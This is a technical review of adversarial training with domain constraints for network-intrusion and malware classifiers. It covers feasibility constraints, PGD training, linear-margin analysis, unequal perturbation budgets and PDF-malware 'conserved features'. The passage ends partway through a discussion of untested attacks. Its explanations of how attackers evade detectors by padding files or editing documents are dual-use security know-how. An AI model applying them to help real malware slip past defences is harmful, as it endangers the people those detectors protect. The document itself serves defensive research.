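# Adversarial training with domain constraints for intrusion and malware classifiers

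## Evasion attacks, feature spaces and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters some inputs so that the classifier mislabels them, and the classifier then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method largely on images, but its most obvious use is in security, where classifiers flag malware, phishing pages, intrusions and botnet traffic (the traffic of hijacked computers under one operator's control). Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that image classifiers have few real adversaries, while ransomware developers must get past anti-malware products to collect a ransom.

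Changing one number in the description of a network connection may produce a description that fits no possible connection, whereas a picture is still a picture after a pixel changes to any other valid colour. Adversarial training with domain constraints uses only alterations that the rules of the domain allow. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes a classifier more robust, against which attackers, and how much it reduces accuracy or increases false alarms and computation.

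### From packets to a label

*A new method for flow-based network intrusion detection* (2019) defines a network flow as a set of packets that travel between two endpoints within a given time and share fixed properties, such as the source and destination addresses. Suppose an infected computer sends the server that controls it ten packets, totaling 1,200 bytes, in four seconds. A program that watches the network records those three numbers and derives others from them, including a mean packet size of 120 bytes and a rate of 300 bytes per second. Real detectors use many more numbers; Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses 82 per flow. This list of numbers is the feature vector, the classifier's only input. The classifier turns it into a score and labels the flow malicious if the score is above a threshold. Zaro sets the threshold so that 1% of benign flows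 in a validation sample score above it.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this step as a function $\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$. The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ holds the real objects (flows, files, apps) and the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ holds their vectors. The function usually has no inverse. Ten packets of 120 bytes give the same five numbers as five packets of 100 bytes and five of 140, so the vector does not determine the packets. Some vectors match no possible set of packets, such as one with ten packets, a mean of 120 bytes and a total of 900. For software, $\varphi$ is typically not differentiable either, so an attacker cannot use its gradient to translate a desired change in the vector into a change in the file. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detectors, traces the same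 problem to feature extraction that discards information about the program.

Even an attacker who knows which change $\delta$ would fool the classifier therefore tends to produce $\delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is what Pierazzi and colleagues call the side-effect features. For example, adding a call to a system function in an app requires valid parameters and imported code, which alter other features. In the example flow, padding the packets to raise their mean size also raises their total size and the byte rate. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers this a serious barrier for attackers, and adds that existing packet-level attacks do not include checks that the altered traffic still works as an attack.

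### What the attacker knows and may change

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier labels it benign. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) lists tampering with the training data separately, among training-time attacks.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. Some black-box attackers can query the model and read its scores, some get only the labels, and some have no access and must build a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the result transfers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend that defenders assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. In malware detection,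 knowledge of the model may not be what limits the attacker. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), attacks on actual binaries are almost always black-box, because $\varphi$ blocks the gradient methods that white-box knowledge would otherwise allow.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change by requiring the altered vector $x'$ to satisfy $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ for a distance $\mathcal{D}$. The common $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature, and $L_0$ is the number of features changed. How much a given $\varepsilon$ allows depends on the scale of the features. Zaro measures $\varepsilon$ after taking logarithms and standardising, so a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker multiply a typical modifiable feature by about 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by about 5.

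A small perturbation budget ensures that an altered image still shows the same thing, but it doesn't ensure that an altered program still does the same thing. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether replacing a file-write call with a file-read call counts as a small change, and there is no good answer. For malware, the important thing is that the program keeps its malicious behaviour, as Carlini and colleagues also note.

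### Kinds of constraint

Constraints further limit the allowed changes, and the simplest ones fix features that the attacker cannot control. Zaro's attacker may alter 42 of the 82 features, on the assumption that it controls what its own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies. Server responses, TCP flags and protocol fields stay fixed. An attacker can also have partial control over a feature. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) has a middle category for aggregate statistics that an attacker can shift only by repeating a behaviour over many flows. Strictly speaking, immutable features reflect the attacker's limits rather than the domain's rules, since a flow with a different server reply would still be valid. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) distinguishes the two kinds of constraint and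 then imposes both, which is the usual practice.

Feature values must also have valid types and ranges. A packet count must be a whole number and cannot be negative, and a yes-or-no feature must be 0 or 1. When a protocol takes up three columns, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, exactly one of them must hold a 1. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) writes this rule as $\sum_i x_i = 1$. In some software settings, the attacker may add a feature but not remove one, which is a range constraint on the change to the feature.

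Relations between features are harder to respect, because a valid change to one feature can make another invalid. Bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration, and the mean packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest. Some relations are logical. In Grini and colleagues' data, a TCP connection can carry services such as ssh or smtp, while tftp and ntp use UDP.

A vector can satisfy all of these rules and still not resemble any recorded data. For example, a web request's features could be arithmetically consistent even though it lasts eleven hours and sends one tiny packet every few minutes. A constraint on similarity to real data addresses such cases, usually as a matter of degree. Pierazzi and colleagues mention penalizing altered examples in regions where the training data are sparse. The designer chooses the strength of this penalty, whereas an arithmetic identity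 is fixed.

### Feasible and realizable examples

A feasible example satisfies every specified constraint. A realizable example meets the stronger requirement that a working object exists with that feature vector and keeps the original malicious function. An example can satisfy many constraints without being realizable. Zaro enforces eight arithmetic identities on altered flows but warns that some of these flows may have no corresponding real packet sequence. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* likewise presents its attack as a stress test in feature space and does not claim that an edited packet trace could produce each vector.

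Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions for an attack on the real object:

1. Available transformations. The attacker uses only modifications that he or she can actually carry out, for instance adding code to an app but never deleting any.
2. Preserved semantics. The altered object still does what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice this means passing a suite of tests.
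3. Plausibility. An analyst who inspects the object by hand would take it for a genuine member of its kind.
4. Robustness to preprocessing. The change survives the cleaning that happens before classification. Permissions that an Android app requests but never uses leave its behaviour intact, and a filter for unused permissions removes them.

The first two conditions determine whether a working malicious object exists. The other two concern whether it would get past the people and tools around the classifier, and a paper can meet the first two while neglecting these.

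$\Omega$ denotes the constraints on feature vectors, and $\Gamma$ denotes the four conditions together. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack satisfying $\Gamma$ can exist only if an attack satisfying $\Omega$ exists. The converse requires a much more powerful attacker, whose transformations can produce any permitted change in the features exactly. An attacker editing pixels can roughly do this, but one editing programs rarely can.

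The one-way implication is a good argument for working with vectors. If a classifier makes no error on any vector that satisfies $\Omega$, then no real object can evade it, provided that every vector a real attack could produce satisfies $\Omega$. A rule that is slightly too strict, or a budget that is too small, leaves some real attacks outside the checked region.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

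$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ is an input drawn from the data $D$, $y$ is its true label, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The domain constraints enter the objective through $S$, the set of changes that the attacker may make. The maximum $W$ represents the attack, in which the attacker picks the permitted change that gives the highest loss for a given input and model. Training is the outer minimization, which chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average.

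In practice the two alternate. The training program takes a batch of examples, runs the attack on each against the model as it currently stands, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered versions. Then it takes the next batch and attacks the new model. The cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes which direction of change in each feature raises the loss and takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

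$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a point that has left the permitted region back into it.

If the loss were small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no permitted attack could succeed, and Mądry and colleagues present this guarantee as the main appeal of the formula. However, PGD is not certain to find the true maximum. They argue that it comes close because many runs from random starting points reached similar losses. They tested this on two image datasets, with a ball of small changes as $S$, and the result may not hold when $S$ is restricted by integer and equality constraints.

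Adversarial retraining is simpler than adversarial training: the defender attacks a finished model once, adds the altered examples to the training set and trains again. Those examples expose the old model's errors, but the new model may have different errors that nobody has searched for. Fine-tuning means starting from the parameters of an already trained model, whether the altered examples come from a fixed set or from fresh attacks. Hardening is the general term for all of these, and papers often blur the distinctions. For example, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes adding ready-made, correctly labelled altered malware as acting like "adversarial training", though in the stricter sense this is retraining.

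### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Robust accuracy is accuracy after a stated attack with a stated budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack produces a valid example that the classifier mislabels. Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious flows, and an attack on those 950 gets 190 through. The success rate is 20%, and robust accuracy on the malicious flows is 76%. Counting the 50 flows the detector had already missed as successes, and dividing by all 1,000, would give a success rate of 24%, so a difference between two papers' success rates may come from the choice of denominator.

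Clean accuracy can also mislead operators. If 99% of traffic is benign, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. The false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags, is more informative. At a rate of 1%, a million benign flows a day produce 10,000 false alarms.

Counting invalid examples makes a classifier look more fragile than it is, because an attack that ignores the constraints is credited with a success whenever it fools the model, even if no real object could have the resulting feature vector. Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found that up to 82% of altered examples from standard attacks broke the rules of their domain, and Grini and colleagues report up to 80.3%. Deleting the invalid examples after the attack, as Grini and colleagues do, can make the classifier look more robust than it is. The attack was not confined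 to the valid region, so the few examples that remain are a poor guide to what a search inside it would find. Zaro restored the arithmetic identities after every step of the attack, which did not measurably weaken it.

Another mistake is to test only with the attack used in training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can adapt to that attack, for example through gradient masking, where the gradient no longer points towards the model's errors even though they remain. A second attack helps only if it works differently, and they count PGD and the basic iterative method as nearly the same attack.

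An attack may also be too weak to find a model's errors. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, Zaro's convolutional network still detected 75.8% of malicious flows under a PGD attack transferred from another model. Detection fell to 22.0% under white-box PGD and to 18.7% under a search that used only the model's scores. Carlini and colleagues expect an attack without gradients to do worse than one with them, so this result suggests that even the white-box attack missed some errors, although the 18.7% figure comes from a smaller sample of flows.

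To check for this, one can confirm that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate and that a large enough budget lets nearly every attack through. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack tests its own convergence, but it searches a plain ball around each input and would need adapting to respect the rules of network traffic. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) designs separate attacks for each of thirteen published defences, on the view that a claim of robustness needs an attack built against that defence.

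Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. Researchers can occasionally prove that no evasion exists. For a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), Zaro used a solver to search the whole permitted region at a budget of 0.2 and proved this for at least 99.8% of the flows tested. The proof covers only that region and those flows, so it does not rule out evasion by an attacker who can change a feature that Zaro held fixed.

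## What constraints change in the training objective

In the training objective of Mądry and colleagues, domain constraints shrink $S$, the set of changes open to the attacker. A smaller $S$ either lowers the worst-case loss or leaves it unchanged. For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the size of the drop, and most of the arguments for and against constrained training appear in that simple case.

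### The penalty on a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. It labels a flow malicious if the score is positive. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a malicious flow and $-1$ for a benign one. The margin

$$m = y\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

is positive when the label is correct, and its size is the amount by which the score can move before the label flips.

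A change $\delta$ to the flow moves the margin by $y\, w \cdot \delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot \delta$ never exceeds $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$ in absolute value, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along $w$ or directly against it. An attacker who may choose any $\delta$ of $L_2$ length (ordinary straight-line length) up to $\varepsilon$ therefore does the most damage by moving the full distance in the direction $-y\,w$. The remaining margin is

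$$m - \varepsilon \|w\|.$$

The usual losses fall as the margin grows, so adversarial training against the ball is ordinary training with $\varepsilon\|w\|$ subtracted from every margin. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved a similar equivalence for support vector machines, whose standard training penalises large weights, in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) give the margin result for any norm in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. An $L_\infty$ budget subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. An $L_1$ budget, which limits the total change over all features, subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the largest absolute weight and so favours classifiers that spread their weight evenly. This fits *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), where evenly spread weights raised the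 number of changes needed to evade an Android malware detector about tenfold.

Suppose the attacker can change only the mutable features $M$. Every entry of $\delta$ outside $M$ is then zero, so the other weights don't contribute to $w \cdot \delta$ and the amount subtracted shrinks to $\varepsilon\|w_M\|$, where $w_M$ contains the weights of the mutable features.

Linear rules between features, such as "bytes sent plus bytes received equals total bytes", take the form $Ax = c$. *ConAML* (2020), a paper on attacks against industrial sensor systems, proves that an altered vector still obeys such rules exactly when $A\delta = 0$. The changes that satisfy this equation form the null space of $A$. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto it, which is $I - A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} A$ if no rule repeats another. A permitted change is its own projection, so $w \cdot \delta = w \cdot P\delta = Pw \cdot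 \delta$, and the same inequality gives a worst-case margin of

$$m - \varepsilon \|Pw\|.$$

Masking is the special case in which every rule has the form $\delta_i = 0$. Some non-linear rules become linear after a change of scale. For example, total bytes equals packet count times mean packet size, so the logarithm of total bytes is the sum of the logarithms of packet count and mean packet size.

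As an illustration with invented numbers, take $w = (3, 4)$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and an immutable second feature. The length of $w$ is 5, so the penalty over the whole ball is $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$. When only the first feature can change, the penalty is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. A malicious flow with a margin of 2.0 then has a worst-case margin of $-0.5$ without the constraint and $+0.5$ with it, so it fails only the unconstrained test. The unconstrained attack $\delta = (-0.3, -0.4)$ lowers the score by 2.5, of which 1.6 comes from changing the immutable feature.

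A rule doesn't always help this much. Suppose both features are mutable but must rise and fall by the same amount. Then $Pw = (3.5, 3.5)$ and the penalty is 2.47, barely below 2.5, because the rule permits almost exactly the direction the attacker wanted. If the two features must instead keep a fixed sum, $Pw = (-0.5, 0.5)$ and the penalty falls to 0.35. The number of constraints in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much they restrict the attacker.

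### The prediction for clean accuracy

In training against the full ball, the optimizer can reduce the penalty by shrinking either weight in the example. With the mask, only shrinking the first weight reduces the penalty, so the penalty doesn't limit how much the classifier relies on the feature the attacker can't change. Constrained training should therefore reduce clean accuracy less than training against the full ball.

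The difference matters most for borderline flows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that the penalty is subtracted from the model's score inside the loss, so it fades once predictions are confident enough. Subtracting 2.5 from a margin of 20 barely changes the loss. For the flow with a margin of 2.0, the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ is 0.13 with no attack, 0.47 under the constrained attack and 0.97 under the unconstrained one.

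Robustness over the full ball is sometimes impossible. Suppose a benign and a malicious flow have the same value for the mutable feature and differ by 0.8 in the immutable one. Balls of radius 0.5 around them overlap, and no classifier, however complex, can give both labels to the shared points. The mask removes this conflict because it allows changes only to the mutable feature, which keeps the two flows on separate parallel lines.

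This is a prediction about accuracy, and the algebra alone doesn't establish it. For any given weights, the constrained worst-case loss is no higher than the unconstrained one, but a lower training loss need not mean fewer errors on new data. The prediction does address a real weakness of the method. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on classifiers for tabular data, calls adversarial training the most widely used defence but lists its poor balance between robustness and clean accuracy as a key limitation. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) warns that training logistic regression with too large an $\varepsilon$ can even push it towards wrong predictions on natural data.

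### The containment argument and its limits

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that training on unconstrained adversarial examples protected a botnet detector but not a malware detector. Unconstrained training would be enough if it made the model correct everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$, because the feasible changes are a subset of all changes within that distance. In the example, any flow that is still classified correctly after a penalty of 2.5 is also classified correctly after one of 1.5. Ordinary PGD is fast, comes with standard software and doesn't require anyone to write down the rules of network traffic, so where it does protect the model, the defender saves a good deal of effort and gives up only some clean accuracy.

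The logic is sound, so the argument can fail only if a premise is false, and one premise is that the real attack stays inside the ball. In the example, a margin of 2.5 is just enough against the full ball at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and it also protects against an attacker who can change only the first feature, up to a distance of 0.83. The guarantee doesn't hold beyond that distance, and a constrained attacker may well go further. Someone who can append unlimited harmless content to a program can move a few features very far. In *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of defences for deep networks on tabular data, one adversarially trained network for phishing addresses had a robust accuracy of 0% at an $L_2$ budget of 5, ten times the benchmark's standard budget. The right budget may also differ between targets. According to *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*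 (2022), training against an attacker with a bounded cost is, in some scenarios, a poor defence against one who weighs what each target is worth.

Training may also fail to make the model correct everywhere in the ball, because it corrects errors only where the training attack finds them. In a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst point of an $L_\infty$ ball. In a deep network, PGD returns one bad point per run, usually an infeasible one, and correcting the model there may not fix a feasible error elsewhere. A short search can also miss many errors. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), two botnet detectors that had looked robust fell below 40% robust accuracy when the number of search steps doubled to 200, and to zero at 1,000 steps. Constrained attacks can miss errors too. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature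 Space* (2021), Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained a credit-scoring network on examples from their gradient attack, C-PGD. Their evolutionary search, MoEvA2, still succeeded on 94.9% of inputs, compared with 97.5% before retraining, though it had four times the training budget, so its greater reach also contributed.

Finally, the model may lack the capacity to be robust on the whole ball. The training objective doesn't distinguish possible flows from impossible ones, so a small model may lose robustness in a feasible direction to gain some in an infeasible one. The overlapping balls are the extreme case, where more capacity would not help.

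### Ways to enforce constraints during training

The simplest method, masking, sets the gradient of every immutable feature to zero so that the attack never changes those features. Projection removes the part of each step that would violate a constraint. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes projection for the linear balance equations of power systems. Repair lets the attack change some features freely and then recomputes the features that depend on them, as in *ConAML* and in FENCE, an attack on botnet detectors.

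Projection and repair can both produce valid vectors, but the resulting attacks can differ in strength. Suppose the gradient of the loss is $(3, 4)$ and the two features must keep a fixed sum. *ConAML* repairs a step by keeping the first entry and recomputing the second, which gives the direction $(3, -3)$. A step in that direction lowers the loss, which the attacker wants to raise. Projection gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which raises it. Repairing only at the end is riskier still. When Simonetto and colleagues passed finished PGD examples to a mathematical solver, the solver either found no valid vector within the budget or returned one that no longer fooled the classifier.

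Penalty methods, including C-PGD, subtract from the attacker's objective a measure of how badly an example breaks each rule. The penalty's weight is hard to choose because a small one leaves rules broken and a very large one outweighs the rest of the objective. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, combine a squared penalty with a multiplier for each constraint that the algorithm adjusts as it runs, so moderate penalty weights are enough. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) instead uses a generative model to bring altered examples closer to satisfying the rules. It reports violations about a tenth the size of those from the next-best attack, with robust accuracy close to that under PGD, but it tests the method only as an attack, not in training.

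Search methods such as MoEvA2 keep a population of candidate examples and select those that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that satisfy the domain constraints. They need no gradient, so they also work on random forests, but they are much slower than gradient-based methods.

### Unequal budgets for different features

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, keep the ball and change its shape. Their toy example has two features, one of which tolerates changes of 0.5 before the classes overlap and the other 0.8. A common radius of 0.5 leaves the second feature underprotected, and a common radius of 0.8 makes the classes collide along the first. An ellipse with a separate radius for each feature avoids both problems. In general, the attacker must satisfy

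$$\|T\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

for some matrix $T$. (Erdemir and colleagues write it as $\Omega$, the letter that Pierazzi and colleagues use for the constraints themselves.) Training is otherwise ordinary PGD training, except that a change which exceeds the budget shrinks until $\|T\delta\|_p = \varepsilon$.

If $T$ is diagonal, it scales each feature's perturbation separately, and for an $L_2$ budget the linear derivation gives a penalty of $\varepsilon\|T^{-1}w\|$. With $w = (3,4)$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $T = \mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, the penalty is 1.80, between the 2.5 of the full ball and the 1.5 of the mask. As the second diagonal entry grows without limit, the penalty approaches 1.5, so a mask is the limiting case of an unequal budget.

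Erdemir and colleagues try several choices of $T$. Two of them give larger budgets to features that matter more to the classification, measured either by each feature's correlation with the label or by Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. This is a guess about which features attackers will change, and an important feature that they can't change needlessly gets a large budget.

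Another choice is the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. It counts a change that follows the usual correlations as smaller than a change of the same Euclidean length that breaks them. In a linear classifier the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of the classifier's score over the data used to compute $\Sigma$. If those data obey a linear rule exactly, they don't vary in the direction that would break it, so no perturbation is allowed in that direction. The covariance can come from all the training data or only from the benign examples, and using only benign examples steers the altered examples towards what benign inputs look like.

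None of this guarantees a feasible example. Packet counts can still be fractional, and a rule involving a product of features can be violated. Simonetto and colleagues describe examples made this way as more restricted but not totally feasible. Erdemir and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, a smaller Mahalanobis distance makes an altered example more probable under the data distribution, but byte counts are not Gaussian.

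Their largest security test used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training samples and 2,381 features per Windows program. They trained the same four-layer network with each kind of budget, choosing $\varepsilon$ so that the average $L_2$ size of the changes was about equal. They then tested each network on 9,000 working malware files that attacks had altered by adding bytes. They also trained a masked version, in which PGD could change only the three groups of features that these attacks affect. The table gives the percentage of altered files that each network detected. A network with standard training detected 73%.

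| Average size of training changes | Uniform budget | Benign-covariance budget | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| 6.7 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 11 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| 18 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 95.8 |

The mask's lead over the uniform budget grows from 2.6 points to 7.4 as the changes get larger. This roughly fits the linear argument, since training with a larger ball wastes more effort on features the attacker can't change. The covariance budget's lead shrinks to about half a point, within the reported error at size 18. But the mask had a big advantage because its designers knew which features the test attacks would change. Its results show how much correct constraints help, and an attack on other features might do much better against it.

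The average also hides large differences between attacks. Of 1,000 files built to evade the standard network, 832 evaded it, 233 evaded the uniformly trained network at size 25, and 25 evaded the masked one. One kind of padding evaded the standard network 35 times in 1,000 and each of these two hardened networks about 50 times. No attack adapted to the network under test. The attacks either padded files in a fixed way or optimized them against other models, so all these detection rates are probably optimistic.

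Erdemir and colleagues tested PDF malware classifiers with EvadeML, a search attack that edits the documents themselves. The classifier with standard training stopped 11.1% of the altered files, compared with 87.4% for uniform adversarial training and 92.9% for the benign-covariance budget. Clean accuracy fell from 99.5% with standard training to 97.6% with uniform adversarial training and 97.8% with the benign-covariance budget.

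That 0.2-point gap is in the direction the linear argument predicts, but the evidence on clean accuracy is weak overall. On EMBER, the three networks in the table stay within 0.5 points of each other at every size. On a third task, detecting spam accounts on Twitter, the unequal budgets are ahead by up to 1.2 points in one set of runs and slightly behind at most sizes in another. The robustness gains on spam are mostly larger, although at one training size the classifier detected 89.1% of attacked spammers with the benign-covariance budget and 89.6% with the uniform budget.

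The spam experiments also bear on the containment argument. An ellipse with the same average size as a ball extends beyond it in some directions, so Erdemir and colleagues also trained a model on changes that fit inside both. They then attacked all the models with ordinary PGD at a budget of 0.7, well inside the training ball of radius 1. The model trained on the whole ball detected 88.4% of the attacked spammers, the one trained on the overlap 91.3%, and the one trained on the full ellipse 93.1%. If training on the whole ball had found and fixed the worst cases throughout it, training on only part of the ball should not have done better against these attacks.

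For deep networks, the linear penalty reappears in a method that proves robustness instead of testing it. The method replaces the network with a simpler outer approximation to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. This bound subtracts a term of the form $\varepsilon\|T^{-1}v\|$, where $v$ takes the place of the weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the method certified 34.7% of 1,000 spammers against the ordinary ball for the uniformly trained network, and 43.0% for the one trained with the benign-covariance budget. Against the Mahalanobis ellipse, it certified 80.2% and 81.3%, respectively. The ellipse is a differently shaped region, so the increase from 43.0% to 81.3% doesn't mean the network is more robust.

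## PDF malware and the features that malicious files must keep

PDF malware is well suited to testing these ideas because researchers can alter a real document, open it in a sandbox (an isolated machine that records what a file does) and check that its exploit still works. Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, used such files to test whether training on altered vectors protects a detector from altered documents.

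A PDF is a collection of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. Following the references from the root object gives a tree, in which each object has a path. The path /OpenAction/JS, for instance, leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues studied four detectors, two of which use these paths. SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths are present, and its successor Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, which leaves 961 features. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R keeps the numerical values, while PDFRate-B reduces each to zero or non-zero. All four detectors are support vector machines trained on about 10,000 files from Contagio, a public collection.

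### Finding the conserved features

A conserved feature is one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function. For example, an attacker can delete the script at /OpenAction/JS, but if that script carries the exploit, the file becomes harmless. In network traffic, by contrast, features of a server's reply are held fixed because the attacker has no control over them.

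Tong and colleagues find these features by experiment. For each malicious file, a program deletes one object at a time, rebuilds the document and opens it in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour, the feature isn't conserved. The program then replaces each remaining object with one from a benign file, and discards the feature if the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour. Different files need different objects, so a last step merges the results into a single list. It drops a feature, and any features that depend on it, if the files that don't need it outnumber those that do by at least three to one.

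For SL2013, this leaves eight features: /Pages, /OpenAction and two paths below it, and /Names and three paths below it. Hidost has seven and PDFRate-B has four. PDFRate-R has none because the definition covers only binary features.

Ordinary feature selection wouldn't find the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues limited a linear classifier to eight SL2013 features, three of the eight it selected were conserved, and it needed 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. A feature can separate malicious files from benign ones well just because many attackers don't bother to add something they easily could, such as an author's name. Conversely, a malicious file may need its /Pages object, but that object doesn't help identify it because benign files have one too.

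A classifier that uses only the eight conserved features is therefore hard to evade but not very accurate. It withstood every attack by EvadeML, the search attack that edits documents, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 4%. A detector that flags any file with JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-positive rate.

### Training with the conserved features held fixed

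Let $x_M$ be the vector of a malicious file, $f$ the classifier's score (higher means more malicious) and $C$ the set of conserved features. The attack used in training looks for a vector $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2 \quad \text{subject to } x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for all } i \in C.$$

The objective penalizes each change through $\lambda$ instead of setting a perturbation budget. When the features are binary, the sum is the number of changed features, so with $\lambda = 0.005$ a change is worthwhile if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. The algorithm tries changing one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helps, and repeats this from several random starting points. The condition on $C$ adds a mask, like the one in the linear example, to what is otherwise an ordinary feature-space attack.

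The mask is slightly too strict because it forbids adding conserved features as well as removing them. An attacker could add an /OpenAction object to a file whose exploit starts in another way.

The training program attacks the malicious training examples, adds the resulting vectors to the training set, and trains a new classifier. It repeats these steps until it finds no new evasions or reaches a fixed number of rounds. Because each round attacks the current classifier, this is closer to adversarial training than to one-off retraining. For comparison, Tong and colleagues ran the same loop using EvadeML to produce the altered examples. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects, reads the classifier's score, and uses the sandbox to keep only working malware, so its examples are realizable and not merely feasible.

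The table gives the percentage of 100 held-out malicious files for which EvadeML failed to produce a working file that the detector labelled benign.

| Detector | No hardening | Feature-space training | Same, conserved features fixed | Training on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

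With 100 test files, differences of two or three points could be chance, but the gains of 25 and 30 points from holding the conserved features fixed are large. On PDFRate, training on unconstrained vectors was enough without this constraint. Whether such training works against real malicious files depends on the features, as its later failure on Windows malware also suggests.

The constraint also reduced the harm that adversarial training does to performance on unaltered files. Tong and colleagues measure this performance with the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. For SL2013 it was above 99% after unconstrained training and above 99.9% with the conserved features fixed. The difference is small, but unconstrained training made the Hidost detector lose a significant share of its detections at false-positive rates below 1%, where a deployed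 detector would have to operate. This is probably because the unconstrained attack often deletes the exploit, so the classifier must learn to flag documents that contain no exploit and look much like benign ones.

Tong and colleagues call the evidence mixed on how exact the list of conserved features needs to be. They repeated the training with only the JavaScript features fixed, a choice a human expert might have made. SL2013 then withstood all 100 attacks, more than with the full list, but Hidost withstood only 53, fewer than with no constraint at all.

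### Attacks that the training did not use

The table tests SL2013 only against EvadeML, the same attack that produced the training files for its best-scoring defence. Tong and colleagues therefore tried five other attacks.

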